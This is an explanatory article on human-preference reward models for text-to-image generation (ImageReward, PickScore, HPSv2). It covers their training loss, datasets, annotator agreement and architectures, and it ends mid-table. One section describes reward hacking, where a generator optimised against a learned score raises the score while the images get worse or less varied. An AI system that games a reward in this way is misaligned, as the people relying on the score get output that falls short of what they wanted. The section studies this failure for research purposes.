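# Human-preference reward models for image generation: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and their use in ensembles

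## What an image preference reward model is

An image preference reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and returns a number predicting how much people would like that image for that prompt. Researchers use these scores to compare and train text-to-image generators. Three such models came out in 2023. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name, trained on rankings by paid annotators. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, trained on the choices that users of a web app made between images for their own prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, trained on paid annotators' rankings of images from several generators, with some real photographs mixed in. All three are old for the field but still in everyday use. For example, *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and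 Choi, 2026) evaluated a new training method with each of them, using the later 2.1 release of HPSv2.

### Generators and the older scores

A generator starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen denoising steps, each guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. Wu and colleagues show that the starting noise strongly affects the layout of the whole image.

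A generator's score also depends on its guidance scale. At each step, most generators make two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and then push the image in the direction of the difference. The guidance scale sets how hard they push. Kirstain and colleagues found that their users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3. But when Lee and colleagues varied the scale of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 4.5 to 13, its average PickScore peaked at 7 and was lowest at 13. Comparisons of generators' scores are therefore hard to interpret if they leave out the guidance scale.

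Before 2023, researchers mostly used two automatic scores for single images, both based on CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. For each batch of N image–caption pairs, training adjusts the encoders so that the N true pairings have a high cosine similarity, meaning their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and the N² − N false pairings have a low one. A learned temperature scales the similarities before the loss turns them into probabilities.

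The CLIP score is based on that cosine. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues designed it in *CLIPScore* (2021) to grade machine-written captions. Their formula is 2.5 × max(cosine, 0), and they chose 2.5 because the cosines they saw ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. Researchers working on image generators use the score to grade how well an image fits its prompt. Many report the bare cosine, as Xu and colleagues do, so 0.28 in one paper can be the same result as 0.70 in another.

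The other older score is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, the group behind the image collection of the same name. It is a small model on top of CLIP's image features, and LAION trained it on absolute ratings that people gave to photographs and generated pictures. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so it doesn't penalize an attractive picture of the wrong subject.

Each score measures part of what people care about, but neither predicts human choices well alone. On Xu and colleagues' test comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, the CLIP score matched the human choice 54.8% of the time and the aesthetic predictor 57.4%.

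PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP as their backbone, the pretrained network that further training adapts, while ImageReward uses BLIP. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) added cross-attention layers to the text encoder, which let it use the image while it processes the words, and trained this encoder to predict whether a caption belongs to an image. CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and then compares the results, whereas BLIP can relate a particular phrase to a particular part of the image as it encodes the text.

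### The training rule

An image preference reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two images made for the same prompt a person preferred. Training requires a rule that connects the model's scores to these choices.

Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two images. Suppose that each image has some positive strength, and that its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If the strength is e raised to the score, the scores themselves can be any real numbers, and

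P(image 1 wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂).

The middle step divides top and bottom by e^r₁. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The score difference equals the log-odds that image 1 wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. A difference of 1 gives image 1 a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.2 gives it a 55% chance.

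Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so the usual practice is to add up their logarithms and flip the sign:

loss = −log P(the choice the person actually made).

Xu and colleagues minimise this loss. Their annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt. A ranking of k images gives at most k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine images, because tied images yield no pair.

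Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write the loss differently, in a form that looks like another method. They pass the two scores through a softmax, which gives predicted probabilities q₁ and q₂, and minimise the divergence from a label (p₁, p₂):

loss = p₁(log p₁ − log q₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log q₂).

A softmax over two scores is the share-of-strength formula above, so q₁ = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂). If the person chose image 1, the label is (1, 0). The second term and log p₁ are then both zero, which leaves −log q₁, so the rule is the same.

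The models differ in how they treat ties. HPSv2 has no label for them. Kirstain and colleagues label a tie as (0.5, 0.5), which pulls the two scores together because the loss is zero only when they are equal. The table gives the loss, computed with natural logarithms, for a few score differences.

| Score difference | Predicted chance that the higher image wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses | Loss for a tie (PickScore) |
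|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.43 |

Confident mistakes are expensive, and this is what keeps the scores from spreading out without limit. It is also why a difference can be read as a probability, at least for the score that enters the loss. (A published score may be on another scale.)

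The rule gives each image one score for everybody, so it can represent two groups of people with opposite tastes only as a near-even split. It also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Only differences within a prompt count

Now take a trained reward model and add a constant to all its scores for one prompt, say 5 for every image of "a cat on a rooftop". Add some other constant, c(prompt), for every other prompt. Both images in a comparison share a prompt, so

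[r₁ + c(prompt)] − [r₂ + c(prompt)] = r₁ − r₂.

Adding the same constant to the scores of all images for a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Training on human choices therefore determines the score differences between images for the same prompt, but not the overall level of their scores. That level depends on the model's backbone and how training happened to run. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities and the loss. For example, doubling a score difference of 1 raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%.

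Scores are therefore comparable between generators only on the same prompts. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 27.26 on animation prompts and Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores 27.48. This 0.22-point difference can be interpreted because the constant for each prompt cancels. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.65 points lower on concept-art prompts, at 26.61. It may be better at animation, but this larger difference doesn't show that, because nothing in the training data tied the score levels of the two sets of prompts together.

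### Measuring and optimising

A reward model can be used to measure an image generator by scoring the generator's images for a fixed list of prompts and averaging the scores. The same model can also be used to optimise a generator, in which case its scores determine which images the generator will produce. There are three common ways of doing this.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. The generator makes n images for a prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images per prompt, varying the noise and the wording around the prompt, and kept the one PickScore scored highest. Human raters preferred that image to a single random image from the plain prompt in 71.4% of cases. The generator does not change, but each image kept requires n generations.

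A reward model is differentiable, so it can be used to train the generator. Its gradient gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score, and backpropagation carries that gradient into the generator's weights. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, denoises to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, scores it, and backpropagates through that one step. They use late steps because, in a run of 40, the scores of good and bad images became clearly distinguishable only after about step 30.

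GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that began with language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought it to flow-matching generators, the type behind many recent image models, and *DanceGRPO* (2025) made a parallel adaptation. The generator produces a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores them all. Each image then gets an advantage:

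advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the standard deviation of the scores.

Training makes the denoising steps behind above-average images more likely and those behind below-average images less likely. A flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so Liu and colleagues add fresh noise along the way to give the method alternatives to compare. They also penalize drift from the original generator. GRPO needs the score but not its gradient, so a program that counts objects can also serve as the reward. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) put the number of follow-up papers at over 200 by March 2026.

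The undetermined prompt constant does little harm here. It doesn't change which image best-of-n picks or the gradient with respect to the image. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes it; as Lee and colleagues put it, a reward matters only through how it compares samples of the same prompt. The constant can still have a small effect in two cases. ReFL passes the reward through a function that is flat on one side of a threshold, so the reward's absolute level can determine whether an image contributes any gradient. And the Flow-GRPO code, as Lee and colleagues describe it, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which mixes prompts. If the constants vary a lot between prompts, that deviation grows and every update shrinks, although the same images still score above average.

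### Reward hacking

Optimising a generator against a reward model is riskier than using the model only to measure its output, because the generator adapts to the score. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the images match what people want no better, or even less well. It can happen with any learned reward, because the model only estimates human preference and optimisation favours images for which the estimate is too high.

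Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for getting objects, counts and positions right. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, accuracy on that task reached 95%, but the average ImageReward score on a separate set of prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, accuracy was the same and ImageReward rose to 1.03. ImageReward was not used in this training, and its scores showed damage that the accuracy figure did not.

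In the other case, the reward was PickScore itself, which rose from 21.72 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor's score also rose in both runs. The two generators looked about equally good by these scores, but the one trained without the penalty had converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. A score computed from one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety, which is visible only when someone compares several images for the same prompt.

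## How the human preferences were collected

A preference reward model learns the preferences in its training data, so what its score means depends on how researchers collected the comparisons. ImageReward was trained on ImageRewardDB, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 on the second Human Preference Dataset (HPD v2). An earlier score, HPS, was trained on HPD v1.

Building these datasets required deciding who would judge the images, whose prompts to use, which models would generate the images, what instructions to give the judges and whether to allow ties.

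| | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic v1 (training set) | HPD v2 | HPD v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Trained staff of an annotation company | 4,375 users of a web app | 57 paid workers | 2,659 Discord users |
| Prompts | 8,878 from DiffusionDB | 37,523 of the users' own | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | 25,205 of the users' own |
| Images | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Four generators and photographs in training, nine and photographs in the test | Stable Diffusion |
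| Task | Rank 4 to 9 images | Choose between 2 images | Rank 4 images (9 or 10 in the test) | Pick 1 of 2 to 4 images |
| Written criteria | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ties | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Size | 136,892 pairs | 583,747 comparisons | 798,090 pairwise choices | 25,205 picks |

### The judges

Kirstain and colleagues advertised their web app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. Users wanted the pictures, so they had a reason to choose carefully. They also knew what they meant by the prompt, which nobody else can know for certain.

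Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, got similar data for HPD v1 without building an app. On the Stable Foundation Discord server, people generated images by messaging a bot, which returned up to four images per prompt. The user could send one back for refinement. The researchers exported the chat history and treated the image sent back as the preferred one. However, users were choosing which image to refine, and may have liked another one better as it was. Their choice also doesn't show how they would have ranked the remaining images.

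Xu and colleagues criticised data of this sort as "noisy online user clicking" that followed no consistent standard. For ImageRewardDB, they hired annotators through a professional company. Candidates studied written guidelines and took a test, and the researchers rejected those whose answers had low agreement with the researchers' and other annotators' answers. Inspectors then double-checked each annotation and reassigned invalid ones to other annotators. Of the final group, 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

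These annotators judged images for prompts that other people had written, often in a foreign language. The guidelines mention machine translations into Chinese and suggest a web search for unfamiliar words or artists. They also let annotators skip a word they couldn't work out if it didn't seem to affect the scoring. Some judgments of how well an image fits its prompt therefore rest on a partial understanding of the prompt.

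Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 people for HPD v2, who each made more than 1,900 rankings on average. Users averaged 133 comparisons each in Pick-a-Pic and about 9 picks each in HPD v1. One worker's habits can therefore affect HPD v2 far more than a typical user's can affect the other two datasets.

Pick-a-Pic's judges seem the right ones for predicting whether people will like the images they ask for, but their work was harder to control. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login, capped each user at 1,000 interactions (a limit they later raised in steps), and banned people who answered implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app. They still acknowledge that some users may have judged carelessly.

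### The prompts

DiffusionDB is an open collection of 1.8 million prompts with images, gathered from the same Discord server as HPD v1. ImageRewardDB and HPD v2 both draw on it, so three of the four datasets contain material from one community of early Stable Diffusion users. Its members wrote prompts in a distinctive style. For example, one ImageRewardDB prompt asks for a "painting of a holy woman" and then adds "intricate, elegant, highly detailed", the name of the art website ArtStation, and the names of three artists, including Greg Rutkowski. Wu, Sun and colleagues warn that experienced users tuned such prompts to get the best results from Stable Diffusion, and that the prompts differ from normal language.

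Xu and colleagues tried to spread their prompts over many topics. They turned each prompt into a vector with a language model and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours. An algorithm then picked prompts one at a time, rescoring the remaining candidates by how many of their neighbours were still unpicked. To keep the computation manageable, they ran this on 100 batches of about 20,000 prompts and took 100 from each, which gave 10,000 prompts, of which 8,878 remained after annotation. The topics are still uneven, as annotators filed 3,360 prompts under "People" and 2,407 under "Arts", together 65% of the total.

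They also found that images generally got higher average ratings when more of the prompt consisted of phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which people add in the hope of a better picture. This pattern can't directly teach ImageReward to favour those phrases, because the images in a comparison share the same prompt.

For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues measured how often artists' names occur in DiffusionDB prompts, then had ChatGPT remove the style words and turn the rest into a clear sentence. They also used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Workers can more easily tell what a cleaned prompt asks for, particularly where the original listed contradictory styles. But cleaned prompts are no longer what users typed, so someone who uses HPSv2 to score images for long, keyword-heavy prompts is applying it to text unlike that in its preference data.

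Pick-a-Pic's prompts come from the most varied group of people, but they are often repeated. The training set averages 15.6 comparisons per prompt, and Wu, Hao and colleagues consider this repetition a weakness. ImageRewardDB has a similar average, with 15.4 pairs per prompt. The problem is more likely that Pick-a-Pic's comparisons are spread unevenly, since one user may leave a prompt after a single choice while another makes dozens. To avoid overfitting to a few prompts, Kirstain and colleagues gave examples from frequent prompts less weight in training.

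### The images

All four datasets use a narrow range of generators. ImageRewardDB takes its images from DiffusionDB, so they all come from Stable Diffusion, as do those in HPD v1. The images in each HPD v1 choice differ only in the seed. Pick-a-Pic adds some variety by using Stable Diffusion 2.1, several variants of Stable Diffusion XL and a range of guidance scales. Its remaining generator, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

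HPD v2 is broader, but only its test set includes images from all nine generators. Its training images come from four generators and from COCO's photographs. The photographs give HPSv2 examples of how real pictures compare with generated ones, but only for captions of the everyday scenes that COCO covers.

All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier, and the data contain many of their typical faults. Xu and colleagues had annotators tick a box for each kind of defect, and "body problems" such as malformed limbs affected 21% of images on average. Unwanted repetition, such as a second body growing out of the first, affected about 3%. Newer generators presumably make fewer of these mistakes. If so, much of the information in the human choices is of little help in comparing two good modern images.

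Pick-a-Pic keeps the preferred image on screen and replaces the other, so a strong early image can win many comparisons in a row. If every turn ends in a choice, n comparisons for a prompt involve only n + 1 images, whereas separate random pairs would involve 2n. The comparisons are therefore less independent than separate pairs would be, and a user's liking for one picture can influence many of them.

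### What the instructions count as a better image

Xu and colleagues asked their annotators to work in stages. Annotators first categorised the prompt and flagged problems with it. They then rated each image from 1 to 7 on three scales:

- **Image-text alignment**, which is prompt faithfulness: whether the right objects appear, with the right properties and relationships.
- **Fidelity**, meaning that things look as they should. Spider-Man has two legs, a unicorn has one horn, and people don't eat noodles with their hands. A top rating also requires a beautiful picture.
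- **Overall quality**, which takes in alignment, fidelity and harmlessness.

ImageReward's annotators recorded harm separately from their ratings, using checkboxes for sexual content, violence, defamation and psychological discomfort. They then ranked the images, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. This structured process left less room for first impressions than Pick-a-Pic's did.

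The criteria often conflict. For most tasks, the guidelines put fidelity and harmlessness before alignment. An image that does worse on those two criteria can still rank higher, but only if it matches the text clearly better, falls only slightly short on the other two, and has no sensitive faults such as a malformed body. Unwanted repetition counts as a milder defect than other failures of fidelity. If two images match the text equally well but are harmful in different ways, annotators rank the one more likely to hurt the user lower, or mark a tie if that is unclear.

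Wu, Hao and colleagues similarly told their workers to rank an attractive, well-made image above a distorted one, even when the distorted one fit the prompt better. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced a successor dataset, also instructed annotators not to consider only how well the image and text correspond.

For the prompt "two cats on a blue sofa", one image might be an attractive picture of a single cat on a blue sofa, while another shows both cats but gives one of them five legs. The guidelines for ImageRewardDB and HPD v2 both favour the single cat. A reward model trained on either dataset that scores this image higher has learned its data correctly, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of prompt faithfulness will be misled. In Pick-a-Pic, the outcome depends on how much the person who wrote the prompt wanted the second cat, because Kirstain and colleagues asked users which image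 they preferred without setting an order of priorities.

The datasets also differ on sexual and violent content. ImageRewardDB's guidelines rank a less toxic image above a more faithful one, though they allow nudity if the prompt calls for an artwork and the image doesn't show a real person. Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep such material out by blocking certain phrases and banning offenders, but they concede that some remains and could bias the data. Users weren't told to mark it down, and those who asked for a sexual image probably preferred the more explicit result. ImageReward and PickScore may therefore score these images differently because of their training data, regardless of architecture. HPD v1 relied on the Discord bot's own detector, which also let some through.

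### Ties and the number of comparisons

Kirstain and colleagues piloted three formats: four images without ties, two without ties, and two with ties. The last had the highest user engagement and agreement between raters. With ties allowed, users also didn't have to invent a preference between two equally good or equally bad images.

Ties work differently in ImageRewardDB. Annotators dragged the images into five slots, from best to worst, and each slot could hold at most two, so some ties are unavoidable with more than five images. Nine images need four shared slots, leaving at most 36 − 4 = 32 usable pairs. Some recorded ties may mean only that the annotator ran out of slots. These ties do not directly harm ImageReward, which learned from the untied pairs, but the format loses some real preferences.

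HPD v2 has strict rankings, and its published totals can be checked by hand. The training set has 107,515 groups of four images. Each ranking of four gives six pairs, so

107,515 × 6 = 645,090 pairwise choices.

The total only works if each group was ranked once. The test set has 400 groups, which ten people each ranked. Of these groups, 300 hold nine images, giving 36 pairs each, and 100 hold ten images, giving 45 pairs each:

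(300 × 36 + 100 × 45) × 10 = 153,000 pairwise choices.

Together these make 798,090, the number in the abstract of Wu, Hao and colleagues. The abstract goes on to say that the choices concern 433,760 *pairs* of images, which is a slip. The number of images is

107,515 × 4 + 300 × 9 + 100 × 10 = 433,760.

There are 660,390 distinct pairs. Two other figures in the same paper are also inconsistent. The datasheet gives 789,090 comparisons, apparently with two digits swapped, and the table of image sources adds up to 409,576 images, about 24,000 too few.

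The number of pairs in a dataset is a poor measure of how much human judgment went into it. One person's ranking of four images yields six pairs, so a careless ranking can make several pairs wrong. HPD v2's 798,090 choices come from 111,515 rankings, and ImageRewardDB's 136,892 pairs come from 8,878 rankings. Pick-a-Pic's 583,747 comparisons are separate decisions, although many of them share an image. HPD v1's 25,205 choices would give 73,602 pairs if each chosen image were paired with the images the user rejected from the same set.

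### How far people agree

A reward model gives each image one score for everybody, so disagreement between people limits how accurate it can be. The published agreement figures come from different tasks with different chance levels, so the last column of the table rescales them as (agreement − chance) / (100 − chance), which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect agreement.

| Who agrees with whom | Chance | Agreement | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
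|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1: participants with the user's pick from up to four images | 26.1% | 42.0% | 22% |
| HPD v1 study: participants with each other, on DALL·E against Stable Diffusion | 50% | 63.5% | 27% |
| ImageRewardDB: annotators with each other | 50% | 65.3% | 31% |
| ImageRewardDB: researchers with each other | 50% | 71.2% | 42% |
| Pick-a-Pic: outside judges with the user | 56.8% | 68.0% | 26% |
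| HPD v2: a single person on the test set | 50% | 78.1% | 56% |

Most of these figures are low. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on about a third of the pairs, even though they had been selected and trained to apply the same written rules. The sample was small (778 pairs from 40 prompts), but a separate study by Wu, Sun and colleagues found a similar rate on 398 pairs.

Agreement among workers was unusually high for HPD v2. Its written rules may have helped, but the choice of images is a likelier reason, since ImageRewardDB had rules too. The test groups put images from nine generators of very different quality side by side, sometimes with a real photograph, and people agree more easily when one image is plainly worse. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the workers would agree equally well about two images from the same generator.

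The Pick-a-Pic figure has to be read differently, because Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point when only one of the two, the user or the judge, declared a tie. Under that rule, somebody with no information does best by always answering "tie", which earns one point on each real tie and half a point on everything else. A chance level of 56.8% therefore implies that about 14% of the test examples were ties. The outside judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and saw only the prompt and the images. Their score of 68.0% reflects how hard it is to guess a user's choice without knowing what the user had in mind. It doesn't measure how consistent the users themselves were, and Kirstain and colleagues give no figure for that.

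It is tempting to treat agreement between two people as the most that a reward model could achieve, but the real ceiling is usually higher. Suppose that a share p of people prefer the more popular image in some pair. Two people picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

while a model that always chooses the more popular image matches a random person with probability p. For any p between 0.5 and 1, the model does better. If p is 0.7, for example, two people agree 58% of the time and the model matches one of them 70% of the time.

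Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time on average. At that rate, the best possible model would match a single annotator between 65.3% and 77.7% of the time, assuming that annotators choose independently and there are no ties. The lower limit applies if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit if every pair is equally contested. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices better than individual people do by learning what the majority likes, without having better taste.

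One figure from Xu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. They report that an annotator agreed with the annotators' majority view only 53.9% of the time, less often than with another individual annotator. If the majority includes the annotator's own vote, average agreement with the majority cannot be lower than average agreement with another annotator on the same pairs. They may have computed the two figures differently, or one may be wrong, so it is safer not to rely on the 53.9%.

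Except for small agreement samples and HPD v2's test set, the paid datasets have one judgment per group of images, so they don't show how many people would have made the same choice. Xu and colleagues list the single judgment as a limitation of ImageReward and suggest that several annotators per prompt might give more consistent labels. The 466 prompts in ImageReward's test set come from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, so accuracy on it partly measures agreement with the researchers' idea of a good image.

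### The released versions

Xu and colleagues' data is now public, so Kirstain and colleagues' statement that it had not been released is out of date. The repository for *ImageRewardDB* (2023), run by the THUDM group at Tsinghua University, dates back to 21 May 2023. In December 2025, the dataset's Hugging Face page offered the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a choice of four training sets ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts. The page's preview no longer worked because Hugging Face had stopped supporting datasets that need their own loading script. The loading command on the page depends on that script, so downloading the files directly is probably safer.

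The released version lists about 155,600 pairs, more than the 136,892 in the paper. The prompts still total 8,878, so the extra pairs don't come from new prompts. They may be ties. The test set is larger by a similar proportion, with about 7,230 pairs against 6,399 in the paper, which would fit that explanation.

ImageRewardDB gives each image's rank and its separate ratings for alignment, fidelity and overall quality. People who disagree with the dataset's priorities can find and count the pairs in which the less faithful image won, or build a new ranking that puts alignment first.

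Pick-a-Pic has two versions. As of November 2025, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* listed v1 as a download of about 200 GB under the MIT licence, and linked to a much smaller edition with image URLs instead of the images. Kirstain and colleagues also link to v2, which has more than a million examples. Models described as trained on "Pick-a-Pic" may have used either version, and the published PickScore results come from v1. Wu, Hao and colleagues direct readers to the HPSv2 code repository for HPD v2.

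The v1 files record an anonymous user number and the model that generated each image, so an auditor can check how much of the data comes from a few heavy users. For the official split, Kirstain and colleagues drew the validation and test prompts from 1,000 different users and removed those prompts from the training set, but they did not remove the same users' other prompts. A model can therefore learn a test user's taste during training. Testing how well it predicts the choices of new people requires splitting the data by user, which the user numbers make possible.

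## How the three models are built and trained

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "two cats on a blue sofa" and makes a square, 1,024-pixel picture with only one cat. ImageReward's BLIP backbone relates the prompt to the picture while encoding the prompt, whereas the CLIP backbone of PickScore and HPSv2 compares the two only after encoding each separately.

### ImageReward

*ImageReward.py* (Xu, 2023), which computes the score, first shrinks the picture to 224 × 224 pixels. BLIP's image encoder, a ViT-L transformer, then divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each.

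The code then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and BLIP's text encoder passes them through 12 layers. In each layer, the tokens exchange information and then take in information from the image through cross-attention. For each token, cross-attention scores how well it matches every patch, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average of patch information to the token's vector. The vectors for "two" and "cats" can therefore draw on the part of the picture that contains the cat.

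After the last layer, the code keeps only the vector of the first token, a marker placed before the prompt. This 768-number vector can hold information from every word and patch. A small added network of five linear layers, with output sizes of 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and 1, turns the vector into a single number. The code then subtracts a fixed mean from that number and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation.

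Xu and colleagues call the small network an MLP, which normally has non-linear steps between its layers. This one has none. It uses dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero, but only during training. Linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer, so when ImageReward scores an image the whole added network amounts to

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b,

where h₁ to h₇₆₈ are the numbers in the marker's vector. The added network can weigh what BLIP has worked out about the picture and the prompt, but any information about the missing cat has to be in that vector already.

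### PickScore and HPSv2

PickScore and HPSv2 both use the ViT-H/14 version of CLIP, where H stands for "huge" and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. According to Wu and colleagues, its image encoder divides a 224-pixel picture into 16 × 16 = 256 patches, passes them through 32 layers and produces one vector of 1,024 numbers. The text encoder has 24 layers and also produces a vector of 1,024 numbers. Together the two encoders have about a billion parameters.

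The code in the *Model Card for PickScore v1* scales both vectors to length 1, takes their inner product and multiplies it by the temperature T:

score = T × (text vector · image vector).

For vectors of length 1, the inner product is the cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues instead divide by a number τ in training, which is equivalent with T = 1/τ. The temperature is necessary because two images for the same prompt usually have similar cosines. If the cosines were 0.22 and 0.21 and the temperature were 100, the scores would differ by 1, and the predicted chance that the higher-scoring image is preferred would be 73%. Without the temperature, it would barely exceed 50%.

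The text and image interact only in this last step. For the cat picture, the text encoder has to represent "two" without access to the image, and the image encoder has to represent the number of cats without access to the prompt. If the image vector captures "cat on a blue sofa" but not how many cats, the last step can't recover that number. ImageReward's text encoder has access to the image patches in every layer, which in principle makes it easier to relate "two cats" to the picture but doesn't guarantee a correct count.

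PickScore tends to follow attractiveness far more than faithfulness to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for prompt faithfulness, attributes this partly to CLIP's separate encoders and partly to the open-ended question that Pick-a-Pic's users answered. Kirstain and colleagues provide some evidence for the second cause. They compared PickScore with the original CLIP and found that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes at the cost of faithfulness. Both models have the same architecture, so the shift came from the preference training.

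Encoding text and images separately saves computation. To score 100 images for one prompt, PickScore encodes the prompt once, whereas ImageReward runs its text encoder 100 times. A user can also store CLIP's image vectors and compare them with new prompts later.

### What the input limits leave out

Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 picture to 224 × 224 leaves about 5% of the original pixels. Each of the 256 patches then covers 64 × 64 pixels of the original. A finger 15 pixels wide becomes about 3 pixels wide, and a whole hand may fit into one or two patches. An extra finger or a garbled letter can therefore become too faint to affect the score, although large faults, such as a second head, remain visible. People who look at the full-size picture can judge details that the model never receives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how image resolution affects human preferences.

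Resolution doesn't seem to be the whole problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of generated images in which human judges found visible structural faults in one image but not the other. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. ImageReward reached 68%, counting ties as half, even though it also shrinks every image to 224 pixels, so at least some of the faults must have survived the shrinking. ImageReward may have done better because of its backbone or its training data, but the test doesn't show which.

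ImageReward's code scales a picture's shorter side to 224 pixels and then crops the centre, which cuts off part of any picture that isn't square. For a 16:9 picture, it keeps the middle 56% of the width and drops 22% on each side. Anything in the dropped areas, such as a second cat at the far end of a sofa, doesn't affect the score. It is worth checking how PickScore and HPSv2 preprocess wide pictures before using their scores.

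HPSv2 accepts up to 77 tokens of text, including a marker at each end, which leaves 75 for the prompt. PickScore uses the same kind of CLIP and has the same limit. ImageReward's code cuts the prompt at 35 tokens, or about 33 without the markers. ImageReward therefore uses less than half as much of a long prompt as PickScore does, even though *Arena-T2I Hard* describes it as putting more weight on prompt faithfulness.

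Punctuation marks also count as tokens, so keyword prompts reach the limit quickly. Wu and colleagues quote a DiffusionDB prompt for a Star Wars portrait that has 30 words and 10 punctuation marks, which makes at least 40 tokens, and more if the tokeniser splits rare names. HPSv2 can process the whole prompt, but ImageReward cuts off the last few style terms.

Losing "smooth" or "concept art" to the cutoff may not matter much, but the cutoff matters more when a paragraph-long description mentions a new object in every sentence. An image gets no credit for following the prompt if it includes an object named after the cutoff, and no penalty if it leaves the object out. For such prompts, these scores can't measure whether the image shows everything the user asked for. Users can split the description into short statements and check each one with another tool.

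### The training recipes

All three models learn from pairwise comparisons with essentially the same loss. The table shows how their training otherwise differs.

| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | BLIP with ViT-L | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Layers trained | 30% of transformer layers, plus the added network | No frozen layers mentioned | Last 20 of 32 image layers and last 11 of 24 text layers |
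| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 0.0000033 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Training steps | Not given | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hardware | 4 A100 GPUs | 8 A100 GPUs | Not given |
| Choice of settings | Grid search on a validation set | No search | Bayesian optimisation on the test set |

PickScore and HPSv2 had very short training runs. At 128 comparisons per step, 4,000 steps use

4,000 × 128 = 512,000 comparisons.

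This is 88% of Pick-a-Pic's training set and 79% of HPD v2's, so neither run completed a full pass through its data. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in less than an hour. Someone who already has preference data for a particular purpose, such as logo design, could afford to train a similar model, but collecting the comparisons would cost more than the training.

PickScore and HPSv2 also share a backbone, batch size and number of training steps, and their learning rates are nearly equal. When they disagree about an image, the most likely reason is therefore their different training data, though their training recipes also differ in which layers they train and how they weight the examples.

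### What the ImageReward experiments showed

ImageReward quickly overfitted its training comparisons and then did worse on new ones. To counter this, Xu and colleagues froze part of the backbone, leaving those layers at their pretrained values. Freezing 70% of the transformer layers gave the best accuracy in their search, but they don't report the accuracy for other percentages, so it isn't clear how much this choice affects accuracy.

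They also trained versions with different backbones and different numbers of prompts. The table gives the preference accuracy of each version, in per cent.

| Backbone | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts | 8,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
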